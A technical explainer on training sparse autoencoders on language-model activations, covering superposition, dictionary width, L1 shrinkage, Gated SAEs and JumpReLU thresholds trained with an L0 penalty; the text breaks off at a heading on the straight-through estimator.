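# Training sparse autoencoders on language-model activations: sparsity penalties, JumpReLU thresholds and dictionary width

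## Activations, directions and overcomplete dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a long list of numbers that the language model computes while processing text and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a famous bridge, which the individual numbers rarely do. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Anyone training an SAE has to choose how to keep the number of directions in each sum small and how large to make the dictionary.

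### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, for every token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the central activation vector for each token is the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Google released in 2024, the residual stream has 3,584 numbers and passes through 42 layers. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

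*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the report on Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Any one layer's contribution is typically a small fraction of the total, so reconstructing it badly does little harm compared with reconstructing the whole stream badly. SAEs on the stream also take less compute. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose it for their SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet partly because it has fewer dimensions than the model's internal MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately).

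Interpreting an activation vector one number at a time, by looking for texts on which that number is high, mostly fails in large language models. The approach works for some units in image classifiers, where a neuron may respond only to curves, but a typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The approach is even less promising for the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying an invertible linear map to a word embedding, and undoing it in the weights that read the embedding, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. Much the same is true of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect its individual axes to mean anything. If the stream has meaningful directions, they probably don't line up with the axes, and finding them requires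 another method.

### The superposition hypothesis

If a language model represents properties of its input ("features") as directions, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. With no more features than dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others. The superposition hypothesis is that there are more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap, and that the model can tolerate the overlap because only a few features are active at once.

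The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-dimensional example to show why storing more features than dimensions can reduce error. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network can store only one number. It stores the first feature minus the second. To recover the features, it uses a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the ReLU to the stored number gives the first feature, and applying it to the negative of that number gives the second. This fails only when both features are 1, which happens with probability p². Both are then read as 0, so the expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2p². If the network instead stores only the first feature and reads the second as 0, the expected squared error is p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 when storing both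 features and 0.01 when storing one, which is fifty times as large. Storing both gives the larger error when p is above ½.

Tiny networks, at least, also learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept additional ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

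It is less clear how far this applies to real language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that it does. If two features lie on perpendicular axes and both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, although the features still don't overlap or outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite a study with more direct evidence from the Pythia family of language models. In that study, the sum of three early-layer neurons almost perfectly picked out one compound word, while each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. The study did not try to show that the features outnumber the neurons.

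### Dictionaries with more entries than dimensions

Standard methods for finding directions in data, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as the data has dimensions. If superposition is real, that is too few, and one needs an overcomplete dictionary, a set with more directions than the space has dimensions.

Before the idea was applied to language models, Olshausen and Field (1997) used it in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* to study how the primary visual cortex might encode natural images. They had already shown that a code with only a few units active at a time could account for why cells there respond to small, oriented patches of the visual field. In the 1997 paper they were particularly interested in the overcomplete case, where the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions and the elements overlap.

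When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, an activation x has no unique decomposition into those directions. Some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, adds up to zero, and adding any multiple of that combination to a decomposition leaves the total unchanged. With 131,072 directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions, the coefficients can vary in at least 127,488 independent ways without changing the sum. Choosing one decomposition therefore requires an additional rule, which in sparse coding is to prefer a decomposition that uses few directions.

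### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns the dictionary and a fast way of computing the sparse code at the same time. For an activation vector x with n numbers and a dictionary of M directions, where M is much larger than n, it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc has M rows of n numbers, and each row is the detector for one unit of the SAE, called a latent. The latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its row with x, plus its entry in b_enc. The activation function σ sets weak or negative pre-activations to zero, so f(x) is a list of M non-negative numbers, most of them zero. A negative entry in b_enc makes its latent harder to activate, which helps filter out small overlaps with other directions, but under a plain ReLU it also lowers the latent's nonzero activations.

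The second line is the decoder. The M columns of W_dec, each with n numbers, are the dictionary. The columns are usually kept at length 1 during training or rescaled to it afterwards, so that a column gives only a direction and the latent's value gives the amount. The decoder bias b_dec is the reconstruction when no latent is active, and the active directions are added to it. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a report on SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, distinguishes between an encoder view, which covers what inputs activate a latent, and a decoder view, which covers how the dictionary directions are arranged. A latent's encoder row and decoder column usually start out parallel but can diverge during training.

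Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping f(x) sparse. Early SAEs kept it sparse with an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the sum of the latents' values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making f(x) sparser typically makes the reconstruction worse.

### An example by hand

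Take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of three directions of length 1, spaced 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two of the three vectors is −0.5, and the three add up to zero. In this example, the encoder rows equal the decoder columns, both biases are zero and σ is a ReLU.

For x = (2, 0) the pre-activations are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is 2d₁ = (2, 0), which is exact. The codes (3, 1, 1) and (7, 5, 5) also reconstruct x exactly, but they use three directions instead of one.

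Now suppose two directions are present, with x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.866). The pre-activations are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The code omits d₂ and gives d₁ a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 2. These errors come from interference. For example, the 2d₁ term subtracts 1 from the second latent's pre-activation, which cancels the 1 contributed by d₂. No single choice of encoder row fixes this in general, because reading off the right amount of d₁ requires the first row to be (1, 0.577) when d₂ is the other direction present and (1, −0.577) when d₃ is.

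A slower method that searched for the sparsest non-negative code would have found (2, 1, 0). Without the non-negativity constraint, (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) would be equally sparse solutions, since they also reproduce x with two directions. Defenders of the simple encoder argue that a language model processes its own activations with similarly simple operations, so a representation that only an iterative search could decode might be of no use to the model. Shi and colleagues say this argument has not yet been tested empirically. They also use this three-direction arrangement to show that no method can detect the directions when all three are present in equal amounts, because they cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present.

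The interference in this example is severe because the drawing fits three directions into two dimensions, where at least one pair must have a dot product of 0.5 or more in absolute value. This minimum comes from the Welch bound, which falls to about 0.016 for 131,072 directions in 3,584 dimensions. Real dictionaries may have much larger overlaps than that, and many small overlaps can add up, but interference can be far weaker in high-dimensional space than the drawing suggests.

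### Width and expansion factor

The dictionary width is the number of latents, M. The expansion factor is M divided by n, the dimension of the activation vector. An SAE with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream has an expansion factor of 8. One with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B's 3,584-dimensional residual stream has an expansion factor of 36.6.

Since models differ in n, equal widths do not mean equal expansion factors:

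| Model | Stream dimension | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4x | 32x | 256x |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 4.6x | 36.6x | 293x |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 7.1x | 56.9x | 455x |

A "131k SAE" is thus nearly twice as overcomplete on the smallest of these models as on Llama. Templeton and colleagues give the widths of their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet (about 1, 4 and 34 million latents), but we can't calculate how overcomplete they are because Anthropic has not published the model's size. The distinction between width and overcompleteness matters when comparing dictionaries from different models. Within a single model and site it makes no difference, because doubling the width doubles the overcompleteness factor.

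### Three measures and what they miss

Researchers judge an SAE first of all by how sparse its codes are and how well it reconstructs, using three numbers.

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs had an L0 below 300, which is fewer than one in 100,000 of the latents in the largest SAE. L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one, and the average doesn't show how much the count varies between tokens. It also doesn't show whether the SAE uses as many latents as the model has active features.

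The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction:

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 1. Some authors report explained variance instead, usually 1 − FVU, but definitions differ. He and colleagues divide by ‖x‖² without subtracting the mean, which is kinder to the SAE when activations sit far from the origin. If the average activation has squared length 9 and the variance around it is 1, always guessing the average earns an explained variance of 0.9 by their formula and an FVU of 1.

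An SAE can have a low FVU and still miss directions. Suppose the activations in the hand-worked example are 2d₁, 2d₂, 2d₃ and 2d₁ + d₂, equally often. The SAE reconstructs the first three exactly and the fourth with a squared error of 0.75. Its FVU is about 0.05 and its L0 is 1, both of which look excellent. But d₂ is present in two of the four activations, and the second latent is active in only one of them.

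FVU also weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the language model uses that direction. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Braun and colleagues (2024), in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two latents near that direction.

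Delta LM loss is meant to detect this. It is the increase in the language model's prediction loss on some text when x̂ replaces x at the chosen site. Lieberum and colleagues used it as their primary measure of fidelity and FVU as their secondary one, computing both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. FVU was roughly comparable across the sites they tried, but delta LM loss was consistently higher on the residual stream than on the outputs of individual layers, presumably because of the bottleneck. Because delta LM loss is an average over ordinary text, it barely rises when an SAE discards information the model rarely needs, and it doesn't show which behaviour was lost.

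None of the three metrics measures whether the latents are meaningful. One can build an SAE by hand with 2n latents, one for the positive half and one for the negative half of every axis. It copies x perfectly, so its FVU and delta LM loss are zero, but it is exactly as hard to interpret as the original numbers. Its high L0, about 3,584 on Gemma 2 9B, reveals the problem, so fidelity figures mean little without the L0 at which they were measured.

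### Latents and features

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property that the language model represents and for a unit of the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues call the SAE's units "latents" to distinguish the two. Each latent has a row in the encoder and a column in the decoder, whereas a feature is a concept in a theory about the language model. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define and offered three working definitions without committing to any.

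The claim that a trained latent corresponds to a feature is a hypothesis that needs evidence for each latent. The researcher picks the width of a dictionary before training, so the width is not a count of features. Templeton and colleagues describe extracting up to 34 million features, but this figure counts latents, about 65% of which never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Some features may also need more than a single direction to represent them. Shi and colleagues point to language models that represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which an SAE can only approximate with separate directions.

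Checking the hypothesis directly requires data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), as the same survey reports, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated sparse combinations of them and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally frequent, two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder column pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.8). A third design, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each token, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. An SAE can therefore recover the true directions, at least when they are drawn independently and have none of the correlations and hierarchies one would expect in language, but good reconstruction is not evidence that it has done so.

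## The L1 penalty and why it shrinks activations

The first standard recipe for training SAEs on language models adds a single penalty to the reconstruction error. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small models from the Pythia family. Both teams used a ReLU encoder and minimised the average over many activations of

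L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The sum in the second term is the L1 norm of the code, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets how heavily the loss weights that norm relative to reconstruction error.

### Why a sum and not a count

Researchers want few active latents, but gradient descent can't minimise their number (L0) directly. A tiny change to a weight usually moves no latent across zero, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. The L1 norm has a usable gradient because it increases at a rate of 1 with the value of each active latent. Training therefore shrinks each active latent until it reaches zero or until shrinking it further would increase the reconstruction error by more than it reduces the penalty.

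The sum also tends to be smaller for sparser codes. In the three-direction example above, the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (7, 5, 5) all reconstruct the same activation exactly, and their L1 norms are 2, 5 and 17. When one latent of length 1 points in the activation's direction, the triangle inequality implies that no exact code has a smaller L1 norm than the code using that latent alone.

The two measures can disagree when several features are present. Suppose two features at right angles both have strength 1, so the activation has length 1.41. The code with one latent for each feature has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2. But three latents arranged around the combined vector, each about 12° away from it, can reproduce it exactly with an L1 norm of about 1.45. That code gets a lower penalty even though it is less sparse and doesn't represent either feature separately. Cunningham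 and colleagues cite empirical and theoretical work showing that L1-penalised reconstruction can recover the true directions, but this doesn't hold for every arrangement of features.

### Soft thresholding

Even when the SAE activates exactly the right latent, the L1 penalty makes its value too small. Take one latent with a decoder column of length 1, and an activation that contains an amount z of that direction and nothing else. If the latent's value is f, the loss is

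(z − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

Its derivative with respect to f is −2(z − f) + λ, which is zero at f = z − λ/2. If z is λ/2 or less, the loss rises as soon as f leaves zero, so the best value is 0. The optimum is therefore

f = z − λ/2 if z > λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise

This rule is soft thresholding. A ReLU latent can implement it exactly if its encoder row equals its decoder column and its bias is −λ/2.

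With λ = 0.4, an input of 0.5 comes back as 0.3. The loss is then 0.04 for the error plus 0.12 for the penalty, or 0.16 in total. Returning the correct value of 0.5 would cost 0.20, all of it penalty, and returning 0 would cost 0.25. The same λ takes 0.2 off every input that survives:

| True amount | Value after soft thresholding | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |
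| 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4% |

This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, or feature suppression. More training data would not fix it, because the shrunken value minimises the loss. Penalising the number of nonzero activations instead of their sum would set weak inputs to zero and leave the others unchanged, an operation called hard thresholding.

### How much trained SAEs shrink

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for the effect in Pythia-70m. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of its six layers, with an L0 of roughly 13 to 80, and measured the ratio of each reconstruction's length to that of the original activation. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and almost 1 in the last.

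That ratio somewhat overstates the problem. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the original even without shrinkage. If an SAE perfectly reconstructs the part of x that holds 90% of its squared length and omits the rest, the reconstruction is only 95% as long as x. They proposed a measure that doesn't count omissions of this sort:

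γ = (mean of ‖x̂‖²) / (mean of x̂ · x)

γ is the single number by which to divide all the reconstructions to minimize their squared error. It is 1 when the SAE has no overall bias in size and below 1 when the SAE makes reconstructions too small. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on a one-layer model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose. SAEs trained on Pythia-2.8B also showed shrinkage.

Wright and Sharkey tried to repair their SAEs after training. They inserted a multiplier for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then trained some of the parameters further without the sparsity penalty. They kept the encoder frozen because training any part of it, even just the biases, made the codes far less sparse. Training the multipliers and the decoder cut the mean squared error by 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) between the original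 language model and the model running on reconstructions. Training the multipliers alone gave 6% and 16%. These are useful gains for a repair that takes little compute and doesn't change which latents are active, but most of the error and the perplexity gap remain.

One reason may be that a multiplier is the wrong correction for soft thresholding, which subtracts a constant. In the table above, restoring 0.3 to 0.5 requires multiplying by 1.67, while restoring 4.8 to 5 requires multiplying by 1.04. A single multiplier can fully undo the loss only for a feature that always appears with the same strength, as in Wright and Sharkey's theoretical example.

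Wright and Sharkey's measurements also disagreed with the one-latent formula on the effect of frequency. If a feature is present with probability p, p multiplies both the error and the penalty and drops out, so rare and common features should lose the same amount. In the fifth layer's SAE, however, the latents that were active more often received larger multipliers during the repair (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of frequency). Wright and Sharkey had no explanation for this. The formula does not account for overlap among the thousands of latents in a real dictionary.

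*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a more direct test, which Gao and colleagues proposed in their work on TopK SAEs. The test freezes the decoder and the set of latents active on each input, then re-optimises only the latents' values to minimise reconstruction error. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK SAE, which has no penalty on values, re-optimising also reduced the error, but the average value did not change. Some of the 91% may come from correcting interference between latents, which the simple encoder handles badly, so the increase in the values is better evidence of shrinkage.

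### Cheating the penalty by rescaling

The objective above can be lowered without making the latents any sparser. If we halve a latent's encoder row and bias, its value halves, because halving a ReLU's input halves its output. If we also double its decoder column, the reconstruction is unchanged. The same latents are active, but this latent's contribution to the L1 norm has halved. Repeatedly rescaling every latent in this way drives the penalty towards zero.

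Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every dictionary direction at length 1. In the April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Conerly and colleagues let the lengths vary and weighted each latent's value by the length of its decoder column:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Halving fᵢ and doubling dᵢ leaves this product unchanged, so rescaling does not lower the penalty. After training, the SAE can be converted to an equivalent one with decoder columns of length 1 by dividing each column by its length and multiplying the matching encoder row and bias by the same number. Conerly and colleagues thought the weighted penalty was the most important change to their training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Templeton and colleagues used it for all three of their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

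The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the activations, so a reported λ is hard to interpret without knowing how they were normalised. Doubling every activation multiplies the squared error by four and the L1 norm by two, so the same λ then produces much less sparsity. Conerly and colleagues therefore scaled each dataset until its activations had an average length of √n, so that one λ would have roughly the same effect across models. On the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, with 131,072 latents, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and raised the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.25.

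Weighting the penalty by column length does not reduce shrinkage. The product fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, and making it smaller still lowers the penalty. Conerly and colleagues listed shrinkage among the problems they had not yet improved.

### One bias doing two jobs

Even a penalty that ignored the size of the activations would leave some underestimation. *Jumping Ahead* illustrates why: the negative bias that silences a ReLU latent's false positives from interference also lowers its activation when its feature is present.

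Suppose the pre-activation equals the feature's true strength when the feature is present and reaches 0.5 from interference when it is absent. A bias of −0.5 removes the false positives but reduces a true strength of 2 to 1.5. The SAE could compensate by multiplying the encoder row by 4/3 and using a bias of −2/3. Interference of 0.5 would still give 0 and a strength of 2 would give exactly 2, but a strength of 1 would give 0.67 and a strength of 3 would give 3.33. A ReLU's output rises in a straight line from zero at its threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it can match the true strength at no more than one positive value.

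### Gated SAEs

The encoder of an ordinary SAE makes two decisions with one number: whether a latent is active and how large its value should be. The sparsity penalty is necessary for the first decision and only does harm in the second. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to separate them. Leaving aside the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from x at the start, each latent computes

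π = w · x + b_gate

m = ReLU(eʳ w · x + b_mag)

and outputs m if π is positive and 0 otherwise. The gate π only settles whether the latent is active. The magnitude m uses the same direction w with its own scale r and its own bias, so the new encoder needs only two extra numbers per latent. Sharing w in this way makes the Gated SAE equivalent to an ordinary linear encoder followed by a JumpReLU, an activation function with a separate threshold.

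A gate bias of −0.2, with the magnitude bias and r both set to 0, would give the desired result in the example with λ = 0.4. An input of 0.5 makes π equal to 0.3, which is positive, so the latent outputs the full 0.5. An input of 0.15 makes π negative, so the latent outputs 0.

Training the gate takes some care. The gate acts through a step function, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the main reconstruction error has no way to move b_gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a loss with three terms:

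L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_aux‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error of the SAE's actual output. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive parts of the gates, but not to the magnitudes. On its own, this penalty would only push the gate biases down and switch latents off. The third term counteracts this by penalizing the error of x̂_aux, a reconstruction that uses the positive parts of the gates as the latents' values, so a gate must open on inputs where its direction improves the reconstruction.

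The gate values shrink just as an ordinary SAE's activations do, but this does no harm because the trained SAE uses only their sign. The decoder in the auxiliary term is a frozen copy, which stops the shrunken values from influencing the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it, performance fell.

The auxiliary reconstruction raises the compute for each training step by up to half, so "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated SAEs with ordinary ones that have 50% more latents. It varies λ for both and plots L0 against loss recovered, which is 0% for an SAE that always outputs the zero vector and 100% for a perfect one. The Gated SAEs did better at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual stream and MLP output sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same loss. The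 Gated SAEs also had a γ close to 1, which indicates little shrinkage. In a separate study, Anthropic found that Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well, and both significantly better than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

Loss recovered makes every SAE look good because its baseline replaces the residual stream with zeros, which is catastrophic for a language model. A high percentage therefore doesn't mean that the reconstructions lose little. One SAE on Gemma-7B recovered 95.3% of the loss, but the model's prediction loss rose from 2.54 to 3.18 when it ran on the reconstructions. The comparison between the two designs is still fair.

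An experiment on the one-layer model suggests that most of the Gated SAE's improvement comes from better encoder and decoder directions, rather than from removing shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ordinary SAE, froze its directions, and trained a new scale and shift for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE, so the L1 penalty must have been distorting the dictionary as well as the values.

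A second experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a stronger search algorithm to find sparse codes with each trained dictionary. At a target of 10 active latents, an ordinary dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than one trained at about 10, so a heavy penalty seems to produce a worse dictionary even for very sparse codes. The best ordinary dictionary was nearly as good as the best Gated one on this test. They also concede that ordinary SAEs have many barely active latents, which inflate L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Pruning these latents might close some of the gap.

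People also rated 342 latents without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable), the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This evidence is too weak to show that Gated latents are easier to interpret, but it makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely.

### What people still say for smooth penalties

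The best argument for L1 is that an attempt to replace it produced latents that were much harder to interpret. In the February 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and colleagues describe training SAEs with a penalty proportional to tanh(Bf), where B is a constant. For a barely active latent this penalty behaves like L1, but it flattens as f grows, so it puts almost no pressure on strong activations to shrink. The new SAEs recovered more loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. Their latents were harder to interpret because many more of them were active very often, the worst on over 10% of tokens.

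Jermyn and colleagues considered whether penalising strong activations might be useful after all. If the simplest version of that idea were right, a heavy enough tanh penalty would have removed the very frequent latents. It didn't, and they set the method aside. L1 may have a benefit that sparsity and reconstruction figures don't measure, but the team couldn't explain why it would.

By January 2025 Anthropic was using tanh again. The setup in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines a JumpReLU encoder with the penalty

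λ Σᵢ tanh(4 fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖)

For a contribution of size 1 the tanh is 0.999, so the total is close to a count of the clearly active latents, but unlike a count it has a gradient for the weak ones. Conerly and colleagues, who wrote up the method, gave no reason for choosing tanh over a direct L0 penalty and said that they had not tested every decision separately. They also did not say whether the interpretability problem from the year before remained.

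*Aligned Training* (2026) uses another smooth penalty, p-annealing, in some of its experiments on Pythia-160M. The penalty sums the latents' values raised to a power p, which falls towards zero during training. At p = 1 this is L1. At p = 0.5 the penalty pushes a latent with value 100 towards zero a tenth as strongly as one with value 1, and as p approaches zero every active latent adds about the same amount to the penalty. The argument for p-annealing is that it approximates L0 more closely than L1 does while remaining differentiable, and that training still produces an ordinary ReLU SAE.

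Plain L1 is still used outside SAEs in 2026. *FactorEngram* (2026) applies it to the coefficients of a dictionary that serves a language model as a memory for short token sequences, so that each sequence relies on only a few dictionary entries. Shrinkage should matter less there, because the dictionary and the language model are trained together and the coefficients have no fixed activation to reproduce. In regression, where the L1 penalty is much older, shrinkage has a recognised advantage. *The Lambert Penalty* (2026) describes it as stabilising estimates against noise while biasing large effects. That bias is harder to justify in an SAE, whose main purpose is to measure how strongly each direction is present.

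L1 is also simple because it needs no threshold, gate or auxiliary loss. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a widely available training library, describes JumpReLU SAEs as state of the art but warns that they may be trickier to train.

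## JumpReLU thresholds trained with an L0 penalty

The L1 penalty charges for the total size of the latents' values, although what researchers want to keep small is the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed in *Jumping Ahead* how to penalise that number directly. Their SAE differs from the ReLU version in its activation function:

JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

Here H is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A pre-activation z above the threshold θ passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Each latent has its own positive threshold, which training adjusts along with the weights. The function is older than SAEs on language models: Erichson and colleagues named it in 2019, in work on defending networks against adversarial attacks. The training loss is

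L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in the code for x.

Training also can't reduce the L0 penalty by shrinking a latent's activations and enlarging its decoder column to compensate, because this rescaling doesn't change the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the decoder columns at length 1 anyway, and later found that dropping the constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

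### Hard thresholding

In the one-latent example used for the L1 penalty, the activation contains an amount z of the latent's direction and nothing else. If the latent stays silent, the loss is now z². If it is active with value f, the loss is (z − f)² + λ, which is smallest at f = z, where it equals λ. Activating the latent is therefore worthwhile when z² is greater than λ, and the optimum is

f = z if z > √λ, and f = 0 otherwise

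For a single non-negative input, hard thresholding minimizes squared error plus an L0 penalty of λ, and a JumpReLU latent with θ = √λ implements it exactly. With λ = 0.04, the threshold is 0.2. An input of 0.5 stays 0.5, for a loss of 0.04, because setting it to zero would give a loss of 0.25. An input of 0.15 becomes zero because that gives a loss of 0.0225, which is less than the 0.04 penalty for keeping it.

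The L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 had the same cut-off of 0.2, so the two rules are easy to compare:

| True amount | L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | L0 penalty, λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5 |

With an L0 penalty, the sparsity coefficient λ is the amount by which a latent must reduce the squared error on a token to be worth activating. Suppose the activations have a mean squared length of 1, the decoder bias is zero and the active latents' decoder directions are at right angles to each other. Together, the latents can remove at most 1 unit of squared error on average, so with λ = 0.04 the average L0 can't exceed 25. An average L0 of 100 would need a λ of 0.01 or less.

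### Why the threshold has a gradient only on average

θ is hard to train because it appears in the loss only inside step functions. If z is 0.5 and θ is 0.3, raising θ to 0.31 changes neither the latent's output nor the L0 count, so the loss stays the same. The loss changes only when θ passes 0.5, where it jumps. Since the derivative with respect to θ is zero everywhere except at the jump, ordinary backpropagation would return zero for practically every input and θ would never change.

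The loss averaged over many inputs changes smoothly with θ. Raising θ from 0.3 to 0.31 switches the latent off on every input whose pre-activation lies between those two values. The loss jumps on each of these inputs, but a smaller step in θ affects fewer of them, so the average changes less. Gradient descent is meant to follow the gradient of this average.

We can derive that gradient by raising θᵢ by a tiny amount δ. Let πᵢ be the latent's pre-activation and pᵢ its probability density. The latent switches off on a share pᵢ(θᵢ)δ of the inputs. On each of them the penalty falls by λ, but the reconstruction loses the contribution θᵢdᵢ. If r is the error x − x̂ with the latent on, the error with the latent off is r + θᵢdᵢ, and for a column of length 1 the squared error rises by

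2θᵢ dᵢ · r + θᵢ² = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (r + ½θᵢdᵢ)

The vector in brackets on the right is halfway between the error with the latent on and the error with it off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get the same halfway point by setting H(0) = ½, so that a latent exactly at its threshold makes half its contribution to x̂. With that convention we can write the rise as

Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)

and the gradient of the average loss is

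∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

The first term in brackets is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off on inputs that sit exactly at the threshold. Switching it off also reduces the L0 penalty by λ. The density pᵢ(θᵢ) measures how common inputs at the threshold are. If the increase in error is larger than λ, the gradient is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold. If no inputs lie near the threshold, moving it slightly has no effect and the gradient is zero.

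In the one-latent example, the halfway error at the threshold is ½θd, so I = θ² and the gradient is (θ² − λ)p(θ). The gradient is zero at θ = √λ, which matches the hard-thresholding rule. This match depends on using the halfway error. Using the error with the latent on would give I = 0, and the threshold would rise as long as there were inputs to drop. Using the error with the latent off would give I = 2θ² and a threshold of √(λ/2), or 0.14 instead of 0.2.

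The formula also shows why latents need separate thresholds. Suppose only a share q of the inputs at the threshold really contain the latent's direction. On the rest, interference from other directions produces the pre-activation, and the other latents already reconstruct x perfectly. Switching the latent off on these inputs lowers the squared error by θ², so I is −θ². The average of I is then (2q − 1)θ², and the gradient is zero at

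θ = √(λ / (2q − 1))

With q = 0.75 and λ = 0.04, the best threshold is 0.28 instead of 0.2. If half or more of the inputs at the threshold are false positives, the gradient is negative and the threshold keeps rising until it reaches a range where genuine inputs are more common. So a latent with more interference ends up with a higher threshold.

### The straight-through estimator

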